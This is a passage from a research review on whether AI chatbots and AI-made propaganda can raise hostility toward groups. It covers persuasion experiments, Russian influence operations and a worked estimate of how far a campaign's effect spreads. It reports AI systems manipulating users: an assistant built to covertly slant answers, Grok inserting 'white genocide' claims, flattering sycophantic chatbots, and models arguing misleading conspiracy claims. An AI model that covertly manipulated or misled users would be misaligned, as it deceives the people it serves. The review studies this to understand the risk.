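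But accurate claims can still mislead. In all three experiments, most of the claims in favour of conspiracy theories were true, and belief rose by 8 to 13 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers, warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Divisive content often misleads this way. For example, a list of crimes by members of one minority can be entirely accurate and still give a false picture of that minority.

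A correction reversed the increase in belief. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard model, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the correcting AI had access to the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a real campaign would rarely find out, let alone that quickly.

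### Paid listeners and mild subjects

Everybody in these experiments had agreed to take part, and nearly all were taking paid online surveys. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made them more wary. The samples leave out people who would never talk politics with a chatbot, and the experiments did not test whether anyone would sit through such a conversation outside a survey. The human debaters were strangers typing in a chat window. A preacher, a party leader or an uncle whom people already trust might be more persuasive.

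The topics were also mild. A chatbot that will argue about the minimum wage might refuse to argue that a minority is dangerous. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, which are closer to the material of hate campaigns, but they measured whether people believed in a plot, not how they felt about the supposed plotters.

In their Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues did measure feelings toward each candidate's voters. Participants who talked with an AI supporting Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate, rated his voters 5.1 degrees warmer and Karol Nawrocki's voters 4.5 degrees cooler than participants who talked with an AI supporting Nawrocki, the conservative. So a conversation about candidates can change how people feel about one another. But the comparison didn't include a neutral conversation, so each gap could mean that one AI made people like its own candidate's voters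 more, that the other AI made people like those voters less, or both.

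## Can AI persuasion make people dislike a group?

Experiments that deliberately use AI to push groups apart are hard to find. The most direct one is in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), where a chatbot told White Americans that immigrants from Latin America were a separate group. This had no detectable effect, although chatbots that argued the opposite did make people see the two groups as less separate. Other experiments have used AI to improve people's feelings toward political opponents, Jews or refugees, and several worked at first, but the effects faded within weeks. There is still little direct evidence on whether AI could worsen feelings toward a group as effectively as it improves them.

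### A chatbot that argued for separateness

The 658 participants were US-born White adults who were not of Latin American origin. Each began by giving an opinion on how immigrants from Latin America and other Americans could best live together, and then exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. Chance decided which line the chatbot took:

- Everyone living in the United States belongs to one group.
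- The immigrants are both Latin American and American, and the combination is valuable.
- Differences in language and values make the immigrants a separate group, and living together is difficult.
- The control chatbot changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I see immigrants from Latin America as a separate group from Americans." Compared with the control group, people who had heard the case for separateness scored 0.04 SD lower, which is practically no difference. Those who had heard the first line scored 0.32 SD lower, and those who had heard the second 0.29 SD lower. (The paper describes a five-point scale but reports one average of 5.23, so these standardized differences are safer to use than the raw scores.)

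The case for separateness didn't detectably change people's belief in the value of diversity or their willingness to help immigrants either. People given that case signed up for slightly fewer emails from organizations that assist immigrants (0.13 SD), but hardly anyone in any experimental group signed up, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that one conversation is better at loosening group boundaries than at building them, perhaps because people discount an openly adversarial account of another group.

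That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest harmful effect. In standard deviations, the interval around the result for separateness runs from about −0.24 to 0.17. That range includes an increase of 0.1 SD, roughly the size of the cooling of feelings that Piccardi and colleagues produced with hostile posts on X. The evidence that the two directions differ is also weaker than it looks. Based on the reported margins of error, if the inclusive and separating conversations had equal and opposite effects, results as lopsided as these would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

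The team's exclusions weaken the contrast further. After the conversation, participants were asked what the chatbot had mostly talked about, and the team excluded those who chose the wrong answer. This removed 8% of those who had heard the case for separateness and 2% of the control group, but 25% of those who had heard about dual identity and 35% of those who had heard about a single shared identity. The last figure would have been 65% under the team's original rule. Independent coders who read the transcripts found that the chatbot had nearly always argued the position it was assigned, so most of the excluded people had received the treatment. If those who remained were the ones who had taken in the inclusive message, its effect will look larger than it was. This problem affects the comparison between separateness and the control group much less.

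The treatment was also mild compared with real divisive content. Jeboda and colleagues told the chatbot to use arguments and avoid emotional appeals, so it talked about language barriers and conflicting social norms. A campaigner would be more likely to tell a frightening story about a crime. When the team compared the wording of the conversations, the theme of a shared American identity appeared about as often in the separating conversations as in the inclusive ones, which may have made the separating ones less effective.

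None of the questions measured how much participants disliked immigrants. Brewer's work suggests that people can see a group as distinct without disliking it. They can also despise people they regard as fellow citizens, as many American partisans do. The experiment therefore tested one possible step toward hostility, and a null result provides little evidence about fear or disgust.

### Among hostile accounts and hostile debaters

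A campaign could also surround a person with hostile AI accounts that never address them directly. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, built a small imitation of X with 30 AI accounts arguing about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They had 122 people each use it alone for ten minutes. The accounts were confrontational and emotional for some participants, and moderate and willing to admit doubt for others.

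People rated the confrontational debate as far more emotional, by 1.53 SD, and as more of a contest between groups, by 0.73 SD, but their own opinions of basic income didn't change significantly. The largest shift, 0.41 points against basic income on a five-point scale, came when the accounts were confrontational and the feed favoured opponents of the policy, and only about 20 people were in that group. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) reports on the same 122 people, so the two papers amount to one experiment. It concludes that a hostile climate influences opinions without people consciously weighing the arguments, but a non-significant change in a small sample is weak evidence for that.

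The researchers didn't ask whether participants came to dislike anybody. Supporters of basic income aren't much of a social group, and the team chose the topic partly because few people have fixed views on it. Participants wrote an average of 0.28 comments in the confrontational debate and 0.77 in the moderate one, which bears on the worry that swarms of fake accounts could drive moderate people out of public debate. Most participants held moderate views, so they may just have felt out of place in the confrontational debate.

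Arguing directly with an AI doesn't seem to make people more hostile either. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view of a political issue. Most did so with a chatbot, in either a competitive debate or a cooperative discussion, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The gap between how participants rated people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank about as much after a debate (0.34 SD) as after a discussion (0.27 SD). The team had expected people who defended their own side in a debate to become more entrenched and think worse of their opponents.

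But one result went in the harmful direction. People who defended their own side with an AI ended up 0.35 SD less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay. So few people wrote essays that this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It's also another case in which feelings toward opponents and support for democratic norms didn't change together.

### Conversations that made people warmer

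There is much more evidence on conversations meant to reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Americans talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked with a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue they cared about.

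Two other studies tested whether conversations with AI could change attitudes to minorities. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with some of them. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published their report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of conversation with people in Britain and Kenya. An immersive role-play told in the first person worked best.

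| Experiment | Change in feelings right afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact*, 1,104 Democrats | 9.8 degrees warmer toward Republicans than after a chat about cats and dogs | 1.0 degree after a week, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues, chatbot from the other party that agreed | 4.3 degrees warmer toward the other party than after a chat with an agreeing ally | No detectable difference after a month |
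| Rabb and colleagues, everyone | Jews rated 1.0 point more favourably, not significant | — |
| Rabb and colleagues, the 266 who began unfavourable | Jews rated 7.3 points more favourably | About half of each person's change remained after a month, but the groups no longer differed significantly |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, role-play, Britain | No significant change in perceptions of refugees; support for them up 9.7 points | Weaker in a separate two-week study, not significant |

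An immediate gain of almost ten degrees is large, nearly twice the average that Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found for treatments of this kind. In an earlier experiment with 679 Democrats, those who talked with the Republican chatbot for ten minutes rated Republicans at 29 degrees, while those who played Space Invaders or discussed pets rated them at 17. Some of the gain may be the passing effect of one pleasant conversation, because most of it had disappeared a week later. An analysis of rankings, which suits such bunched ratings better, suggests that about a fifth remained.

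The conversations also changed behaviour slightly. In another experiment, participants had to choose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. Of those who had talked with the chatbot, 67% chose to talk to the supporter, compared with 61% of the control group.

Whether such a conversation could work in reverse depends partly on why it works. The chatbots were not especially accurate. The Republican chatbot's support for buying environmentally friendly products averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. But Democrats had guessed even lower, so the chatbot still brought them closer to the truth. In the transcripts, the political chatbots differed from the pet-loving ones mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they were.

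Kim and colleagues tested the effect of surprise more directly. When a chatbot presented as a political opponent agreed with people, the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed by 5.3 degrees. When a chatbot presented as an ally disagreed with them, the gap narrowed by 3.1 degrees, but mostly because people cooled toward their own party, so hostility toward the other party hardly fell. A supposed opponent who disagreed, as people would expect, also seemed to narrow the gap, by 3.0 degrees, but that effect disappeared among participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position.

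The experiment had no neutral conversation, so all of these differences are relative to talking with an ally who agreed. If agreeing allies make people more partisan, some of the apparent improvement comes from avoiding that harm. Participants liked the agreeing ally best and most wanted to repeat that kind of conversation, so a campaign seeking willing listeners would probably start with an agreeing ally.

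The experiment on antisemitism shows that people's beliefs about a group can change without much change in their feelings toward it. Compared with a conversation about working from home, arguing with Claude reduced participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by 13.1 points out of 100. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory did much less, so the reduction probably doesn't come from participants trying to look unprejudiced. Opinions of Jews hardly changed on average, but they did improve among participants who had disliked Jews to begin with. This suggests that the false belief had helped sustain the prejudice in some of them.

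There was a similar split in attitudes toward refugees. In Britain and Kenya, the role-play made people more willing to support refugees and the policies that help them, but it did not clearly change their perceptions of refugees, including how threatening they found them. Factual corrections had no detectable effect in Britain. In Kenya they raised support by 6.9 points, compared with 12.6 for the role-play. In the British experiment, at least, role-playing a story changed people's views more than hearing the facts, which is the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found for policy arguments. Someone trying to make people fear a group would presumably use stories too.

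### Changed opinions and unchanged feelings

AI can also bring people's political opinions closer together without making them like each other more. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, recruited 811 Americans who wanted either more or less support for Ukraine, and had GPT-4o argue for keeping it at its current level. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points on a seven-point scale. Participants said they could better understand people with very different opinions. But they felt no warmer toward such people than the control group did, and were no more inclined to think those people shared their moral values.

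Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinions. That is close to what critics fear from sycophantic AI, which flatters users by agreeing with them. After six minutes with this chatbot, the gap between liberals and conservatives had grown only from 1.80 to 1.84 points. Six minutes is short, though, and a person might talk to a flattering assistant every day for years.

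In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, people felt somewhat warmer toward those on the other side after talking with an AI, and agreed 2.9 points more strongly that opponents shared their moral values. These are before-and-after changes, with no untreated group for comparison. When participants could then divide a dollar with someone who disagreed with them, neither the AI, a human persuader, nor a written text made them more generous.

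Argyle and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger experiments, on immigration and on teachers expressing political views in schools. AI messages moved people's opinions toward the other side by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. People's willingness to see opposing views as reasonable and worthy of respect changed less and inconsistently. So the large effects in the previous section's policy experiments don't necessarily mean that hostility changed too.

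People's opinions may become more extreme while their hostility falls. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was roughly enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. The comments also became less toxic and hostile, and a typical comment fell to around the 20th percentile for toxicity.

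Wang and colleagues think the ideological shift and the rise in civility have partly different causes. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to, which strengthened agreement among allies more than it softened disputes between opponents. The ideological shift was concentrated among less active users, who showed more signs of using AI. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because a politer tone spread.

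This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers had to guess which comments involved AI from features such as length and predictability. They checked for other explanations, including the 2022 midterm elections, but something else may have changed on Reddit at the same time. Polite comments also don't prove warm feelings. ChatGPT may help people express contempt more politely, and a courteous argument that a minority doesn't belong could do more damage than a string of insults. The study also covers ordinary people, not campaigners, using a tool that its makers trained to be civil. An agitator could choose a different tool.

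### Would the same methods work in reverse?

A language model can argue either side of almost any question, and Costello and colleagues found GPT-4o about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. If five minutes with a chatbot can warm Democrats toward Republicans by almost ten degrees, perhaps five minutes with a hostile one could cool them by as much. Piccardi and colleagues' experiments on X offer some support for this, since hiding hostile posts and adding them had effects of similar size.

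American partisans' ratings, though, are unlikely to fall by ten degrees, because many are already near the bottom of the scale. In the control groups of the synthetic contact experiment, Democrats rated Republicans at about 17 degrees on average, and many gave ratings near zero. That average could fall by at most 17 degrees, although it had 83 degrees of room to rise. A hostile chatbot might still deepen the contempt of Democrats who already gave a zero, but the thermometer couldn't measure the change.

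Surprise is also more likely to warm partisans to their opponents here. They tend to imagine those opponents as more extreme than they are, so a fairly ordinary one is better than they expected. A chatbot playing a very extreme opponent would mostly tell them what they already believe.

Both of these points could reverse for a group that people like or know little about. Even among the believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories whom Rabb and colleagues recruited, only 266 of 1,224 rated Jews below 50 out of 100, so most could lower their rating by more than they could raise it. And people in a town who have barely thought about its newest immigrants have no exaggerated picture of them for the truth to correct, so an ugly story would surprise them more. If this reasoning is right, AI persuasion would add the least hostility between Democrats and Republicans, where researchers have measured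 it most.

The antisemitism results give a rough idea of how much a false belief might matter by itself. A fall of 13.1 points in belief went with a rise of 0.95 points in favourability toward Jews, or

0.95 ÷ 13.1 ≈ 0.07 points of favourability for each point of belief.

If this ratio also held in reverse, an AI that raised belief in an antisemitic theory by 13.7 points, as the version of GPT-4o without safeguards did for conspiracy theories in general, would lower favourability toward Jews by about 13.7 × 0.07 ≈ 1 point. Given the margin of error on the original result, the fall could be anywhere from zero to about 2.6 points. The real effect could be larger still, because the opinion of someone who already thinks well of Jews has more room to fall than to rise. Rabb and colleagues also cite a small British experiment by Jolley and colleagues (2019), in which reading the false claim that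 Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11 made people more prejudiced against them. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it shows that a lie about a group can raise hostility toward it in a single sitting.

The need to be accurate also limits a hostile chatbot more than a friendly one. The conversations that warmed people toward the other side could stay close to the truth, because the other side was usually better than people expected. Costello and colleagues found that instructing an AI to use only accurate claims weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories much more than its arguments against them. But this protects a group only if the AI has to be accurate, and even then the AI could carefully select true stories that make the group look bad.

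Nobody knows how long colder feelings toward a group would last. If warmer feelings fade because people return to how they usually feel, colder feelings should fade too. If warmer feelings fade because the news and friends keep reminding people why they disliked the other side, the same reminders would help colder feelings last. No study seems to have followed people for long enough after an AI conversation meant to cool their feelings to tell which explanation is right.

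The warming experiments are good evidence that a conversation can change people's feelings about a group for a few days, but they are a poor guide to how much a hostile conversation would change them. The only direct test suggests that a hostile conversation has a smaller effect than a warming one, but it used a mild treatment, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a harmful effect that would matter.

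### Why so few researchers try to cause hostility

Research ethics probably explain much of this imbalance, although this is an inference from the experiments' designs, and none of the teams gives it as the reason. University ethics boards weigh the risk to participants against what the research might teach. An experiment in which a chatbot makes people warmer toward refugees mainly risks wasting their time. If the chatbot makes them despise refugees instead, participants may go home angrier than they came, and the refugees they meet, who never agreed to take part, may be treated worse.

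The experiments that have gone ahead made compromises to protect participants. Donkers and Ziegler acknowledge that their simulation could harm participants. They told people beforehand that it was an experimental setting, explained afterwards that the accounts were artificial and let anyone withdraw. Jeboda and colleagues also explained the experiment to participants at the end, and their chatbot argued calmly. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that researchers test weak versions of the persuasion people worry about, once, for a few minutes. Small effects in such experiments therefore partly result from the rules researchers follow.

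An agitator works under no such rules and can repeat an emotional message for months, so controlled experiments provide the least evidence about the doses and tactics of most concern. Repetition might not make the message work, though, since it has had little effect in research on reducing animosity.

Researchers could learn more without making anyone hate a real minority. They could invent two groups in a game, have an AI spread rumours about one of them, and watch whether players then cheat its members. People favour their own side even in arbitrary groups, but invented groups have no history of grievance, so the results might understate the effect between real ones. Researchers could also follow each hostile conversation immediately with a correction, as Costello and colleagues did for conspiracy theories. Those corrections reversed the false beliefs, but an ethics board would want to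 know whether a correction also removes the dislike.

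## Can a campaign reach enough people?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers make sure people see the message, either by paying them to talk to a chatbot or by putting hostile posts directly into their feeds. A real campaign has to find its own audience, and the best-documented ones have mostly reached people who already agreed with them. If a campaign showed a tenth of a platform's users the week of hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X, users across the platform would feel about a quarter of a degree colder toward the other side on average. The harm would depend on which users it reached.

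### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was too crude to go unnoticed. Velez and colleagues mention the episode and ran an experiment to test what a subtler attempt could achieve.

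They built an AI assistant similar to ChatGPT, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, although the researchers offered to pay them. Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get familiar with it, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026 the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

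- For 1,422 people, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) toward the side the assistant took, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, that is a change of about 1 percentage point from the covert arguments, compared with 21 from the open conversation.

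One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The team then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Overall, the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with this group.

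But low exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD on people who had at least one such conversation, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had 2.4 times as many of these conversations as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of opinions shifting further over time.

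A passing remark may be too weak to shift opinions. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one. In an earlier test on the same platform, the team paid participants to discuss social media and had the assistant present it favourably to half of them. Their opinions moved by 0.168 SD compared with people who got a balanced account, and the difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later. So an undisclosed slant can shift opinions when people discuss the subject at length.

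Although the assistant was restrained, users who got the covert arguments were more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them (by 0.12 to 0.13 SD) and were less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They didn't detectably use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid for ten conversations a week.

Basic income is an imperfect stand-in for hatred of a group, and in some respects it makes covert persuasion look too easy. The team chose it because few Americans have settled opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems another 1.8%, while immigration made up only 0.3%. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarized issues.

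Other differences suggest that a real campaign might have more effect than the experiment did. The assistant always argued against what a person already believed, whereas an agitator could reinforce suspicions that people already have. An agitator can also stir up hostility in conversations about ordinary subjects such as crime, housing or schools, so the number of conversations about immigration probably understates the opportunities. And many people know as little about a small or newly arrived minority as they do about basic income. The experiment is strong evidence that covert arguments are hard to deliver, but much weaker evidence about how a slanted answer affects someone's feelings about their neighbours, because the team measured only opinions about a policy.

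### What it costs to get people talking

A campaign that doesn't control a chatbot has to persuade people to use one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured what this costs. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, with about 5 points remaining five weeks later. The team then tried to recruit people for such conversations outside an experiment.

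Conversations cost $3.68 each through ads on Meta's platforms, or $2.64 when the ad offered people a dollar to take part, and about $2.39 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. If 5% of conversations permanently change someone's mind, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74, compared with an estimated $100 for ordinary video ads.

That comparison makes chatbots look like a bargain, but it depends on a very pessimistic assumption about the ads. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how large a video ad's effect would be in real life compared with its effect in a survey experiment. The median answer was 14%. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, because field research usually finds tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident. It didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, an ad that costs 5 cents to show would persuade 0.7% of viewers,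 and the price of a persuaded voter would be

$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7.

Chatbots would then cost about seven to ten times as much as ads, even if they worked as well in real life as in the experiment.

Better models should lower the price. The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues compared in 2026 changed 13.6% of people's minds about the minimum wage, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video. But a more persuasive model doesn't get more people to start a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad that offered a dollar, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change 57,000 minds.

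Their ad was also an honest invitation from a university, which people may trust more than an unknown sender. AI is most persuasive in conversation, but this is probably a poor way for an outsider trying to stir up hostility to reach a large public. People have to agree to a conversation, which they don't have to do to see a post or video.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency was the Russian organization that posed as ordinary Americans before the 2016 election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that about 400 people worked on the operation and that it published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, which is only two or three per person. A language model could write 1,000 items in an hour, so AI would have removed most of this labour. It is harder to say whether AI would have enlarged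 the audience.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed during the eight months before the 2016 election. But these posts were a small share of what people could see. In the last month before the election, an average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

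Most people received fewer than the average of four posts a day. If the most exposed 1% of users received 70% of the posts in the last month, as they did over the whole campaign, they had about 280 a day in their feeds and everyone else had about one. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people already followed. The agency therefore depended on real people to spread its posts, and they mostly passed them to others like themselves.

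The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and opinions or votes. For opinions and perceived polarization, they could rule out links larger than 0.2 SD on all but one of 18 measures. An effect of about 0.1 SD, the size of the cooling in the experiment on X, is still possible. The most exposed 1% of the sample was only about 15 people, too few to learn much about how 280 posts a day would affect someone. And since the researchers didn't assign exposure at random, other differences between users could have hidden an effect.

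Those outcomes did not include hostility. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) measured it in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, using surveys they had collected in October and November 2017 for their experiment with opposing bots. Their sample was 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter often. People who interacted with the Russian accounts showed no significant change in their warmth toward the other party, or in how they felt about having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues. Interacting could mean liking or sharing a Russian post, or just following someone who mentioned one of the accounts.

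This is the most relevant study of a real campaign to divide people, but it is a weak test because only 44 people first interacted with the accounts between the two surveys. A simple comparison of those 44 with the other 1,106 people would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were roughly 0.4 SD or larger. Measuring the same people twice helps, but probably not enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD.

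The study does help explain why a large effect was unlikely. Interactions with Russian accounts made up 0.1% of these users' likes, mentions and retweets, and were most common among people who already mainly followed their own side. Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they posted and their tone after Russian accounts contacted them. The finding is reported as a correlation.

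### AI-made propaganda and hate

AI increases how much a campaign can publish. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant, and their daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous high level. The site also covered a wider range of topics and published more about crime and guns.

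The extra output did not make the site less credible to the 880 Americans who read its articles in a survey experiment. But copying an article already took hardly any work, so AI may have helped the operators mainly by letting them slant mainstream and foreign-language news as they wished.

However, the rewritten articles were mostly there to make the site look real, so that its operators could plant a smaller number of invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The site gained its reach from people who already had an audience, much as the Russian accounts had in 2016.

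OpenAI reached a similar view from investigating misuse of its own models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that AI-generated content did not by itself decide how much engagement operations got, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it probably mattered more. Some operators have tried to reach people through someone who already has an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian operations that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. OpenAI can see only the operations that use its models, so it will miss the ones that run on models anyone can download.

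Some material is aimed more directly at a group. CyberWell tracks antisemitism on social media, and its *AI-Generated Antisemitism* collects AI-made posts that it had confirmed as antisemitic. The main themes were portrayals of Jews as greedy, mockery of the Holocaust, and calls for violence after events in the news. ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026) summarizes an analysis of AI-generated posts during Germany's 2025 election campaign. Negative stereotyping was one of the three recurring patterns in the posts.

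These sources measure different things, and most of them stop before the question of whether anyone became more hostile.

| Material | Output | Views or reach | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts, 2016 (Eady and colleagues) | Almost 1,000 items a week on all platforms | 32 million Americans potentially exposed on Twitter | Not measured; no link with policy opinions |
| Russian accounts, 2017 (Bail and colleagues) | Not measured | 3.7% of the sample interacted for the first time within a month | No significant change |
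| DC Weekly, 2023 (Wack and colleagues) | 2.4 times as many articles a day | Not measured | Not measured |
| German election, 2025 (ZeMKI) | About 69,000 AI-made posts from 5,000 accounts, 7% of them from accounts of the far-right party AfD | Not reported | Not measured |
| Antisemitic posts, January 2025 to February 2026 (CyberWell) | 307 posts | Over 30 million views | Not measured |
| China-linked operation on US data centers, 2026 (OpenAI) | Not reported | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | Not measured |

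The posts CyberWell collected averaged almost 100,000 views each, so AI-made hate can find viewers. But CyberWell didn't choose the posts at random, and popular posts are easier to find. A view may also be a glance, a repeat view by the same person, or a view by someone appalled by the post. Almost all the posts dated from June 2025 or later, which is consistent with a sharp rise in such material but may partly reflect when CyberWell searched.

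Some of this material comes from people who aren't trying to divide anyone. In the first issue of the academic journal Digital Hate Review, Makhortykh and Kuznetsova discuss the fabricated photographs of Nazi concentration camps that circulated in the summer of 2025, apparently because platforms pay for popular posts. They worry that such viral cases distract researchers from less visible distortions in ordinary uses of AI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion.

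### A worked estimate

Since nobody has measured how much hostility an AI campaign causes across a population, the best one can do is combine results from different studies. Suppose a campaign gives 10% of a platform's users the dose that Piccardi and colleagues used, 10.9 extra hostile posts a day for a week, with the same effect of 2.48 degrees, and nobody else changes. The average user's warmth then falls by

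0.10 × 2.48 ≈ 0.25 degrees,

or about 0.01 SD if the standard deviation is 25 degrees. With the two ends of the experiment's 95% interval, 0.17 and 4.79 degrees, the average falls by anything from 0.02 to 0.48 degrees.

The central figure equals about five months of the long-run growth in American affective polarization, at 0.6 degrees a year, although the national growth lasted. The central figure is also an average over the platform's users only. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016, and on a platform of that size, the average fall among all adults would be 0.05 degrees.

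The dose takes a great many posts. For every million people reached, the campaign needs

10.9 × 1,000,000 ≈ 11 million post views a day.

That figure counts every post placed in a feed. Participants in the experiment seem to have looked at only about four extra hostile posts a day, so the number people see could be closer to 4 million.

Twitter reported 288 million views of the Russian agency's posts between 1 September and 15 November 2016, or 3.8 million a day. That would give the dose to about 350,000 people at 11 views each per day, or about 950,000 at four. Eady and colleagues put the number of American Twitter users at about 51 million, so one of the best-known influence operations had enough views for only 0.7% to 1.9% of them. Reaching 10% would have taken roughly 5 to 15 times as many views. Twitter later identified more Russian accounts, so the true number of views was higher, but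 many of the posts were probably not hostile. All the views in CyberWell's collection, which built up over 14 months, would give a million people the dose for about three to eight days.

The 10% in the estimate is therefore a generous figure for an outside campaign. Here is what happens to the average when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were:

| Assumption | Average cooling among users |
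|---|---|
| Starting case: 10% reached, 2.48 degrees each, measured the next day | 0.25 degrees |
| Reach of 1% | 0.02 |
| Reach of 50% | 1.24 |
| Effect at the bottom of the interval, 0.17 degrees | 0.02 |
| Effect at the top of the interval, 4.79 degrees | 0.48 |
| Campaign stops, and 10% of the effect remains a week later | 0.02 |
| Campaign stops, and 57% of the effect remains five weeks later | 0.14 |
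| Campaign continues, and 10% of each week's effect carries over to the next | 0.28 |
| Campaign continues, and each week's effect fades to 57% over five weeks | 2.3 |

Both fading rates come from chatbot experiments. Democrats who had talked with a simulated Republican kept about 10% of their added warmth after a week. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an index of policy opinions remained after five weeks.

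For a single burst of posts, reach matters most. Users who share hostile posts can increase a campaign's reach from 1% to 10%, and the platform's operator can reach everyone. Making the posts more potent matters less, since even the top of the interval only doubles the result, and personalizing the arguments seems to add little.

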